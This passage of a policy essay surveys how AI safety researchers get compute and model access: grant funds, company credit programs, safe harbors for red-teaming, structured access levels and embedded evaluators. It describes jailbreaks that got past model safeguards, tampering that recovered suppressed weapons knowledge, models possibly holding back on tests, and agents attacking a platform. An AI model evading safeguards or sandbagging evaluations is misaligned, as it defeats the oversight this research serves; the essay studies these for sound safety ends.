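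One of the fund's projects shows how close safety research can be to work that AI companies would pay for. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Its behavior follows a known probability distribution, which may make it easier to predict and steer what a model learns. According to AISI, they will also test whether a related change to the model's design can speed up training and improve performance.

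In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) measured a version of this problem in the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to claim progress on safety. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so the researchers could use the statistical method of principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores to a single number for general capability, which captured roughly three-quarters of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

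Scores on many of the safety benchmarks rose closely with general capability. The correlation was around 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgment. A company could therefore raise its score on either just by building a more capable model, then advertise the result as a safety improvement, which is what the study's title refers to. On WMDP, however, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked less safe. The choice of measure also mattered. Of two common measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one rose almost in step with capability and the other barely did.

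The models and some of the benchmarks in the study are now old. The study compared finished models, so it does not show that any particular safety method makes a model more capable. But it still weakens the objection, because it found that some safety properties can be separated from general capability and gave a way to check which ones.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) builds on this by separating honesty from accuracy. It first asks a model what it believes and then pressures it to say something else, so a model that is merely wrong does not count as lying. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a researcher who raises the honesty score has probably done more than make the model smarter. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) raises a similar question about dual-use skills, inviting researchers to find out whether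 training can improve a model's defensive cyber skills while barely improving its offensive ones.

A reserve could use the same method to check projects. Suppose that among existing models, a 10-point rise in general capability usually comes with an 8-point rise on some safety test. The nonprofit researcher finds that one of her five training methods raises capability by 5 points and safety by 12. The usual pattern predicts a safety gain of only 4, so the other 8 points are evidence of a real safety improvement. An extra gain of one or two points would be weak evidence, because scores from small models are noisy. Running the capability tests would take little compute compared with training fifteen models. She should not lose her grant because capability rose, since a safer model that is also more useful has a better chance of being adopted.

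This check does not work for theory or most interpretability research, which may produce no new model to test, and it comes after the compute has been used. A better question for choosing projects is whether a company would do the work anyway. AISI already asks this in its Challenge Fund, which is meant for research that would not happen without the grant, but the question is not among the Alignment Project's five tests. Adding it would spare reviewers from drawing an exact line between safety and capability. Silverstein and Ganguli could get public money to study predictability and leave the search for faster training to industry.

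### When AI companies help pay

OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also support it, but the February announcements do not include the amounts. Research into the failures of AI systems could embarrass all four companies. NAIRR's company partners have a similar conflict of interest, but in the Alignment Project companies also contribute cash that may pay a critic's salary.

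OpenAI says that its grant does not influence selection and only pays for more of the projects the fund had already vetted. This is plausible for the first round, because OpenAI joined after the deadline for full proposals. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, also helps administer the money, which makes the link between OpenAI and the recipients less direct.

The fund's general rules are less reassuring, because AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic and Amazon were already members when the first round opened, so they could have done this then, and OpenAI could do it in any future round. The guidance does not require a company to withdraw from reviewing proposals about its own products.

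To guard against conflicts of interest among reviewers, AISI considers them from the first stage, keeps research sponsors off the final panel, and has published a list of the winners. But some of the fund's expert advisers have ties to AI companies or applicants. The government lists Zico Kolter as a Carnegie Mellon professor, but Kolter also joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants. AISI says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, which need not include choosing winners. It would still help if AISI published who stepped aside from which decisions.

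The conflict probably matters little for most of the current projects. AISI highlights three of the 60, and none of them looks for faults in a particular company's product. One reason may be that the fund's scope favors new methods over scrutiny of existing products. As at NAIRR, the companies' involvement may also discourage the toughest proposals.

Refusing company money would be costly, because OpenAI's share alone could pay for about twelve average projects. AISI could instead put company contributions into a common pot and let only its independent panel decide how to spend them. Companies could still comment on whether proposals are technically feasible, except those that test their own models. Each grant letter should also guarantee that no funder can delay or veto a paper. Companies that only want to support independent research should have little reason to object to these terms.

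## Company programs for outside researchers

AI companies also run programs to support outside researchers. The rules of these programs matter for public compute too, because a researcher who gets OpenAI credits through NAIRR still uses OpenAI's commercial service, where the company's usage policy presumably applies.

### A thousand dollars and a quarterly deadline

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits for its API, which lets their software query a model. The credits work with any publicly available OpenAI model and expire after a year. OpenAI reviews applications only in March, June, September and December. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, successful applicants can expect their credits four to six weeks after a review is complete. A researcher who wants to test a model released in March but just misses that month's review may therefore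 have no credits until late July or August.

Applicants to OpenAI's program must be affiliated with a university, another research organization or a nonprofit that does research. Like ACCESS and NAIRR, the program excludes independent researchers, but it accepts applicants from any country where OpenAI offers its API. Credits stay with the institution named in the application, so a researcher who changes universities has to apply again. Researchers who run out of credits can submit a new application describing their progress.

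A $1,000 award is enough for many studies of chatbots but very few studies of AI agents. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens. A red-teamer who sends 500 prompts 20 times each, at about 1,000 tokens per exchange, uses 10 million tokens and spends $100. An agent may use a million tokens on a single task, so running 200 such tasks five times each would cost $10,000.

OpenAI names alignment, robustness, interpretability and misuse among the subjects it wants to support, although API credits are of little use for interpretability.

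### Red-teaming without an exemption

On its program page, OpenAI invites proposals on how people could misuse its models and on new approaches to red-teaming, but it does not exempt successful applicants from its usage policy. Safety researchers who believe OpenAI has warned them or removed their access by mistake can appeal through the help center. The program's pages include no deadline for a decision and no guarantee of an independent reviewer. Credits can still expire during an appeal, and OpenAI does not reinstate expired credits.

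Anthropic applies the same rule in its AI for Science Program, which gives credits mainly to researchers in biology and other natural sciences. In a published answer to red-teamers who don't want their accounts flagged, Anthropic says it acts whenever an organization's prompts reach its "violation rate thresholds". It adds that exemptions would make the program hard to sustain, presumably because staff would have to check each one.

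A threshold based on rates is hard on testers. Anthropic's program page does not give the figure, but if the limit were 5% of an organization's prompts, a red-teamer with 1,000 attack prompts would have to send 19,000 harmless ones to stay at the limit. Someone who wanted to misuse the model could stay well below it by hiding a few dangerous requests among ordinary work.

### More money, earlier models or fuller answers

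Some company programs offer more than OpenAI's small credit award, usually in return for closer vetting or stricter conditions.

| Program | What accepted researchers get | What they do not get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits | Unreleased models, or an exemption from the usage policy |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Up to $20,000 in credits | Unreleased models, or an exemption from the usage policy |
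| OpenAI early access (2024) | Some models before release | Any assurance that access will last |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | A stipend, compute, credits and a mentor | Access to internal systems |
| OpenAI trusted access for biology | Fuller answers on biology | Help with weapons |

Anthropic's science credits last six months, and staff review applications on the first Monday of each month. Safety researchers could apply because computer science is an eligible field, but the program's emphasis on biology makes them less likely to succeed. Reviewers also screen each proposal for biological misuse, which NAIRR's published criteria do not cover. Passing this screening gives researchers no extra permissions, because the credits cover only the standard models.

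The program's official rules, which Anthropic updated in August 2026, exclude residents of China, Russia, Iran and several other places. Recipients must take part in surveys and interviews. They also allow Anthropic to use their names and photographs in advertising forever, except where the law forbids it. That would be awkward for an evaluator who later published negative findings about Claude, since readers might question the evaluator's independence. Anthropic can cancel the program at any time, and recipients agree not to make any claim if it does.

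OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) offered safety researchers a chance to test models before release, including the reasoning model o3-mini. Researchers could use the access only for safety work and could not share it. OpenAI could read their prompts and the model's answers to enforce the terms, and could withdraw any feature without notice. The terms did not require researchers to give OpenAI feedback or get its approval for their papers. But they banned using a model's outputs to train another model, so a researcher could not train a small monitor on examples of the new model's deceptive answers. OpenAI may well use different terms for newer models.

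Independent researchers have a better chance with the Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI (2026) announced in April. OpenAI values research ability over formal credentials and pays fellows a monthly stipend, whereas NAIRR leaves salaries to other funders. The first fellowships run from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, and each fellow must produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows work closely with OpenAI mentors, which is good for developing a new safety method but bad for testing OpenAI's claims about its own models, because the company would know the plan from the start.

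### Vetted access for biology

Because a provider cannot tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker by their questions alone, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying who is asking and why. OpenAI now does this for biology.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form is for organizations. OpenAI asks them to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls against insider threats, and a named person who monitors how staff use the access. Insider controls might include background checks, regular reviews of who has access, and splitting sensitive duties between people. The organization must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse, unauthorized access or breach of the terms.

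OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion. The organization must also cover outsiders' claims that arise from use that breaks the terms; Isambard-AI similarly requires organizations to cover certain claims by outsiders. A large hospital probably has all these controls already, but a two-person evaluation group can't meaningfully split sensitive duties, and its named monitor would have only one colleague to monitor.

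Approved organizations can use OpenAI's main models for the biology work described in their application. OpenAI says that in a similar program for selected institutions, its models may give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still refuse to help with weapons. An evaluator could apply for trusted access, since the approved uses include biosafety and biosecurity, but the remaining safeguards would block the answers that a dangerous-capability evaluation needs.

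OpenAI also uses vetting to decide which models an organization can use from GPT-Rosalind, its separate family for the life sciences. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of approval. Discovery covers everyday work such as analyzing data, with stricter monitoring. Research covers more advanced biology and includes newer models, and an organization with Discovery approval needs another review to get it. Laboratories at US universities can apply for a free academic plan, which lets their scientists use the model in ChatGPT but doesn't include API access, so an evaluator would struggle to run thousands of test questions.

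GPT-Rosalind was at first available only to qualified business customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that eligible organizations worldwide could apply from September. People without approval have complained that the general models now refuse ordinary work. *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, reports blocks on debugging code and searching for papers since the release of GPT-5.6. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, another user objects that vetting by institution disadvantages scientists in Brazil and other countries outside the main research centers.

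Two forum posts can't show how common these problems are, but vetting by institution would be expected to cause them. OpenAI could reduce them by also accrediting individuals, as secure data centres do, and by letting a university or public program provide the security controls that a small group lacks.

### The safe harbor proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) made the fullest case for protecting red-teamers. It compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney, and found that none fully protected good-faith safety research. Several of the companies had promised not to sue people who looked for traditional security flaws, such as ways into another user's account, but those promises generally did not cover people who made a model produce hate speech or dangerous instructions. Meta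 and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a visible process for appealing a suspension.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator plagiarized other people's work. Losing an account could cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open another. Most of the evidence about researchers' fears came from the authors' informal talks with one another and with colleagues. They acknowledge that this sample left out anyone who had been too worried to start such research, so it gives no reliable rate of suspensions and may understate how many people the companies' policies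 deterred.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is not to sue researchers who follow published rules. Researchers would have to test only the systems covered, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. The promise would protect researchers from lawsuits by the company but not from criminal charges, such as those for producing images that are illegal in some countries whatever the purpose.

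The second promise, a technical safe harbor, would protect the researcher's account from suspension. A university, a nonprofit or NAIRR could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, researchers could register their plans with the company and, if it suspended them, appeal to an independent reviewer, who would decide in perhaps 30 days.

People who want to misuse a model could exploit these promises by posing as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do rather than on whether they call themselves researchers. Anyone who breaks the law or publishes an attack too early loses it. Registration would help guard against impostors, because the company could compare a flagged account's activity with its stated plan. If someone registered a study of racist language and then asked for nerve-agent recipes, the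 company could suspend the account and contact the person's university.

This reply is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event. It is weaker for account suspensions, because a company cannot take back a dangerous answer. But a technical safe harbor leaves a model's refusals in place, so an impostor would gain only more attempts to get around them. Those attempts are more valuable now than in 2024 because models know more. A sensible compromise would be to protect most red-teaming after simple registration and require identity checks for work on biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. Longpre and colleagues themselves wanted more evidence on the balance between wider testing and misuse.

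### Who has adopted one

OpenAI acted first, extending its legal safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and some academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the paper. Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. OpenAI has therefore adopted part of the legal half of the proposal. It has not adopted the technical half, because under the terms of its Researcher Access Program, researchers it has promised not to sue can still lose their accounts.

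*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) describes more limited steps at two other companies. Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its API if researchers reported what they found, but made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic began paying for "universal" jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. The paper concludes that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, and that governments should require it if companies will not provide it voluntarily.

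In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programs for other companies, published an AI safe harbor, which is standard wording that any of its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue researchers, grant them limited exemptions from the terms of service, and support them if someone else takes legal action against them. According to CyberScoop, it builds on a 2022 decision by the US Justice Department to stop prosecuting good-faith security research. HackerOne (2026) named no company that had adopted the safe harbor. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted the safe harbor.

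Companies have been more willing to offer bounties, which are payments for finding particular flaws. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty that covers attacks that hijack an AI agent with hidden instructions, as long as they work at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through separate private campaigns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five of the program's biology safety questions.

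A bounty gives a red-teamer permission and sometimes pays well, but the company chooses the question. The company may also control what the red-teamer can reveal. OpenAI, for example, requires the biology testers it accepts to sign a nondisclosure agreement. A researcher who wants to compare five companies' models on the same dangerous questions and publish the results needs a safe harbor from all five. Public programs are in a good position to ask companies for safe harbors. NAIRR could require any company whose credits it distributes to keep approved researchers' accounts open while an independent reviewer looks into a complaint.

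### Between the award and the first use

A researcher who is awarded AI access may still lack an institution's permission to use it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) calls this the "authorization gap". Lavinda examined the public terms of ten programs as they stood on September 19, 2026. AI companies ran six of them, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program. The others were NAIRR and three programs run by universities or a consortium.

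Nine of the ten programs stated who could apply. Six did not state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether recipients used their access or what they achieved. The ten programs had only three hidden requirements that only a researcher's institution could meet, though Lavinda had expected many. The terms were much less clear about what happened after the award. In at least eight programs, they did not clearly establish that a recipient could begin the intended work without further action by their institution.

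Lavinda also followed a case at a US university that told its staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. A researcher there had received a workspace for 25 people and asked whether supervised students could use it with public data. Eighteen days after the system created a ticket, nobody had given a substantive reply. For someone with six months of Anthropic credits, that wait would take up about a tenth of the award period.

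Lavinda was that researcher, and a single case can show that such a delay happens but not how often. The comparison of programs is also limited, since it covers only ten, mostly American, and their public terms may differ from what they do in practice. Two separate AI-assisted passes classified the documents. They agreed completely on duration, but their Cohen's kappa on whether an award led directly to use was only 0.275, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Even where they agreed completely, both passes may have made the same mistake.

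The choice of documents also affects the results. Lavinda recorded no stated duration for NAIRR, but NAIRR's September 2025 call offered projects of up to 12 months, so some of the missing information may have been on another page. That is still a nuisance for applicants, but it is easier to fix than if a program had never decided how long access lasts.

The study mainly recommends that programs record how many recipients start using their awards, how long that takes, and whether they are still working after a fixed period such as 90 days. This recommendation is sound and takes little effort to follow. Safety researchers would also benefit if programs recorded how many recipients' accounts the company suspended. Starting the expiry period at first use would keep university delays from reducing the time researchers have to use their awards.

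### When the model disappears

Researchers who have credits and permission to use a model can still lose access to it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners working on cyber defense. Three days later, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers.

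The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that every other model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and that the original order gave no details of the government's concern. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back for a group of US organizations, while Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for other partners, including those abroad. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce.

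Suppose an evaluator had been halfway through testing Fable 5 on 1,000 questions about computer security. The credits still worked on Anthropic's other models, which stayed online, but answers from another model could not complete the study. Waiting until July would not have fully solved the problem, because Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

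A careless evaluator could therefore mix two models' answers in one score. If Fable 5 would get 70% of the questions right and Opus 4.8 would get 50%, and the system sent a random fifth of the questions to Opus 4.8, the combined score would be 66%. Anthropic notifies users when this happens, so a careful evaluator can count those answers separately. Even then, the June and July results would come from different systems with the same name.

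The episode could also discourage researchers from reporting jailbreaks, because a report might take the model away from everyone, including their own team. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If governments accepted such a scale, researchers could better predict what a report might lead to. Public programs could also use it to decide which attack methods a team should hold back, although people outside the companies should do the scoring.

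No contract with a company can guarantee access against a government order, but better terms could limit the damage. Programs could pause the expiry of credits while a model is unavailable, let researchers transfer unused credits to another company's model, and tell them the date of every change to a model's safeguards. Evaluators can protect themselves by saving every answer as they go and running the same questions on an open model whose weights they have already downloaded. The open model gives them a comparison they can repeat later, though it won't replace the missing results.

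## Structured access to closed models

Structured access could let approved outsiders study a closed model in more depth than API credits allow, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

### From controlled use to research access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed that developers let people use powerful AI systems without publishing them, preferably through a cloud service. Others could then benefit from a model while its developer kept some control over how they used it, which the developer would lose by publishing it. The developer would have to limit what people used the system for and stop them from getting around those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. This is much easier when the software runs on the developer's computers than on the user's.

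Commercial APIs now work roughly this way. But Shevlane was mainly concerned with misuse, and safety researchers need to make some of the modifications that such a system is meant to prevent.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, asked how much access third-party researchers need. They wanted companies to provide "minimal sufficient access", meaning enough for the study and no more. According to the paper, researchers need to know exactly which model they are using and to keep using that version after the company replaces it. They also need to see the probabilities behind each word, control how the model chooses between words, and retrain it on their own examples.

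Another request was for families of models that differ in only one respect. If a chatbot flatters its users, for example, a researcher may want to know whether the cause is its size or its final stage of training. To find out, she needs a smaller version and a version that skipped that stage. The company probably has both versions but doesn't sell them.

A company could add most of these functions to an existing API without sending anyone the weights. Keeping an old version available is mainly a matter of money, since it occupies GPUs that could be serving customers. Interpretability research is harder to support because researchers want to read and alter numerical values inside the model, which commercial APIs do not allow.

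### What each level of access can measure

With black-box access, a researcher can measure how often a model behaves badly on the prompts she tries. If 1,000 prompts produce no dangerous answer, she can be 95% confident that the true rate for similar prompts is below about 0.3%, but she learns nothing about kinds of prompts she did not think of. Charnock and colleagues point out that no practical amount of sampling covers everything a person could type, so the result depends heavily on the tester's technique.

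Grey-box access makes rare behavior easier to measure. If a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of beginning its reply to a request with "Yes" instead of a refusal, a researcher who sees only the replies would have to send the request about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of observing this once. If the interface shows the probability of each next word, she can read the figure after one attempt. Charnock and colleagues also count retraining a model on the tester's own data as grey-box access. Retraining can show whether a model still has an ability that its safety training has suppressed.

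White-box access lets a researcher investigate why a model gave an answer. A model that fails a chemistry test may lack the knowledge, or it may have recognized the test and held back, and its answers could look the same either way. A researcher who can see the model's internal activity can train a small detector on cases where she knows which explanation is right, then apply it to the doubtful ones. She can also alter the activity and see whether correct answers appear, which is better evidence than a correlation. Neither method is foolproof; for example, the detector may have learned an incidental feature of its training cases.

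### Does deeper access change the findings?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a January 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, made the best-known case that auditors need to do more than prompt a model. They collected research in which testers who could see or change a model's internals found failures that prompting had missed, and argued that auditors should also see documents such as training records. Much of the evidence came from small or open models, because outsiders could not examine the internals of the leading closed ones.

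A year later, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the approaches directly in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, using eight methods meant to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that another team had released, for 65 models in all. Then they tried to recover the knowledge in eleven ways. Five changed only the model's input text, and six changed its internal activity or its weights.

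They measured the knowledge with multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP, the weapons-knowledge test. The original model got 70% right. After the most successful forgetting method, it got 26%, which is about chance. The best text-only attempt to recover the knowledge raised the score to 28%, which would reassure most evaluators, but the best attempt that changed the model itself raised it to 66%.

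Retraining recovered at least as much knowledge as the best text-only attempt in 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own text-only method, which it had kept secret from most of the research team, and retraining did at least as well in 60 of the 65. A tester with only black-box access would probably do worse than these text-only methods did, because some of them used the model's internals to choose the text.

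It is less clear what the result means for a closed model. A company could fairly reply that its customers can't retrain the model, so the 66% applies only if someone steals the weights. But some companies sell retraining as a service, so the danger can exist without theft. Che and colleagues also compare their approach to engineering, where a building must withstand several times its expected load. Tests that changed the model also modestly improved predictions of how well text-only attacks would work. With four tests as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

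The main weakness is that every model came from the same small original, so the gap between 28% and 66% could be larger or smaller in a frontier model. Casper also co-wrote all three works on access depth discussed here, including the one by Charnock and colleagues, so they are not independent endorsements of the same idea. Even so, passing a black-box test is clearly weak evidence that a model has lost a dangerous ability.

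### Three access levels and the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. A company can meet this standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, but the Code does not specify what each involves. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3) to make the standard more specific, with each level including everything in the one before.

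| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time | Matching term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and written reasoning, a helpful-only version, snapshots from training, and a switch for the safety filters | System prompt, outline of training data, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Word probabilities, retraining on the evaluator's own data, and the filters' responses | How the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
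| AL3 | All internals, and any form of retraining | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. They think companies could offer AL2 now.

Even AL1 provides far more access than an ordinary researcher gets from any of the credit programs, and more than some professional evaluators were getting. Outside testers had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less, at most a quarter of the 20 business days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the Code.

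The match between the levels and the Code is the paper's interpretation. The paper acknowledges that the Code leaves room for disagreement and that following best practice may not be enough to comply. Its method is also partly circular, because it infers best practice and the state of the art in part from what companies had already done. If every company offered little, a standard built this way would require little. The 20-day figure is more useful because it comes from the Code itself and does not fall when companies are in a hurry.

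The Code's provisions on monitoring after release may matter more for academics. Signatories must give independent evaluators access to the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with its written reasoning. Under the Code, this access should be free, and companies should publish their criteria for judging applications. The Code also bars companies from retaliating against evaluators who follow certain rules, effectively a safe harbor. However, it requires only an "adequate number" of evaluators, and a company could argue that a handful of specialist firms is adequate.

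### Theft, trade secrets and misuse

Companies are cautious about granting access for several reasons, the most serious being that their model weights could be stolen. Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that someone with white-box access might be able to reconstruct parts of a model and, in extreme cases, its weights. The main protection is to let evaluators work only through an interface or on the company's premises, so that the weights never leave the company's servers.

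Trade secrets are harder to protect when outside researchers can study a closed model. The probabilities a model assigns to words can be enough to reveal details of its size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Nondisclosure agreements reduce this risk, but sometimes the finding itself includes a trade secret. A researcher who discovers that a particular kind of training data makes a model deceptive cannot explain her result without revealing what the company trained it on.

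An evaluator might also misuse a model that lacks safeguards, or carelessly store a list of its weaknesses. Besides the temporary accounts and logs, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving each person only the access their task requires and dividing sensitive duties among several people. They also discuss technical methods that would let an evaluator run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets. These methods are not yet practical for routine use on large models. One of them, the secure enclave, requires all parties to be online at the same time.

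Charnock and colleagues defend wider access by noting that companies already volunteer for outside testing. This supports deep access only weakly, because companies have mostly volunteered shallow access. It supports AL2 more strongly, since companies have already offered most of AL2's features at one time or another.

The security institute RUSI has tried to make judgments about access more systematic. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* proposes a matrix that maps types of access to the risks they create, and recommends access that expires after a fixed time. According to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, there is still no shared definition of access, risk or suitable safeguards, and current arrangements depend largely on private companies.

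### How the National Deep Inference Fabric works

Public white-box structured access already exists, but only for open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, the Northeastern University project that NAIRR supports, hosts large open models on shared GPUs and lets researchers work with their internals from an ordinary laptop. It began with a $9 million NSF grant in 2024.

A researcher first registers for a free key and installs NNsight, a free Python library from the same team. She then writes a short program that names a model, gives it a prompt and lists the points inside the model that she wants to read or change. For example, she might read the activity in the fortieth layer after the model processes the word "Paris", or replace that activity with what the model produced for "Rome".

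When she runs the program in remote mode, NNsight sends her instructions from her laptop to the fabric, where the model is already loaded. The request waits in a queue. The server then runs the model on her prompt, pausing at each point she named to carry out her instruction, and sends back only the values she marked for saving. Many people can share one copy of the model because each person's changes apply only to their own request.

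The models have ranged from GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, to Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of its time. When the fabric first offered the 405B model, researchers had to apply to a pilot program to use it. The selection changes, so researchers planning a long study should check that their model will remain available.

The savings are largest for the biggest models. In 16-bit format, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, so a laboratory would need at least eleven 80-gigabyte H100s just to load it. Each of its 126 layers produces 16,384 numbers per token, for a total of about 4 megabytes. Saving all of these numbers for a 1,000-token prompt would mean downloading about 4 gigabytes. A researcher can avoid this by doing part of her analysis on the server, for example by reducing each layer to a single score and downloading 126 numbers.

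Structured access suits exploratory interpretability work much better than an allocation of GPU-hours, because researchers don't have to estimate the number of runs in advance. Large training experiments still require their own GPUs.

A company could run similar software on a closed model, but it would face a harder security problem than the fabric, whose models anyone can already download. An interface flexible enough to return any internal value might also return the weights. A download limit would help. If each researcher could save only 1 gigabyte a day, one person would need more than two years to copy a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but 100 people working together could do it in just over eight days. The limit would not protect trade secrets, because a secret such as the width of a layer is a single number. To protect those, the company would have to approve the types of result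 researchers could download, such as accuracy scores, and block raw internal activity.

Misuse would need separate controls, because a researcher who can change a model's internal activity may be able to switch off its refusals. The model's written answers could stay on the server until someone had checked them, as tables of results do at a secure data centre.

### Evaluators inside the companies

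In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving a few organizations much deeper access by bringing those organizations' staff into the companies. The change followed an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model, and an evaluator could not check those procedures through any interface to the model.

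Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like" access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

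OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will analyze models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's work and Apollo's four months appear to go beyond earlier access. In January, Charnock and colleagues could find no public case of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model or receiving more than 20 business days of access.

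Outside evaluators still have much narrower access at OpenAI than employees do. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its arrangement is not comparable to that. Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI must approve each person in advance and decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce can publish its requests and whether OpenAI agreed to them.

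Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks access to employees matters because they can point out what evaluators are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

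### Who can change or delay a report

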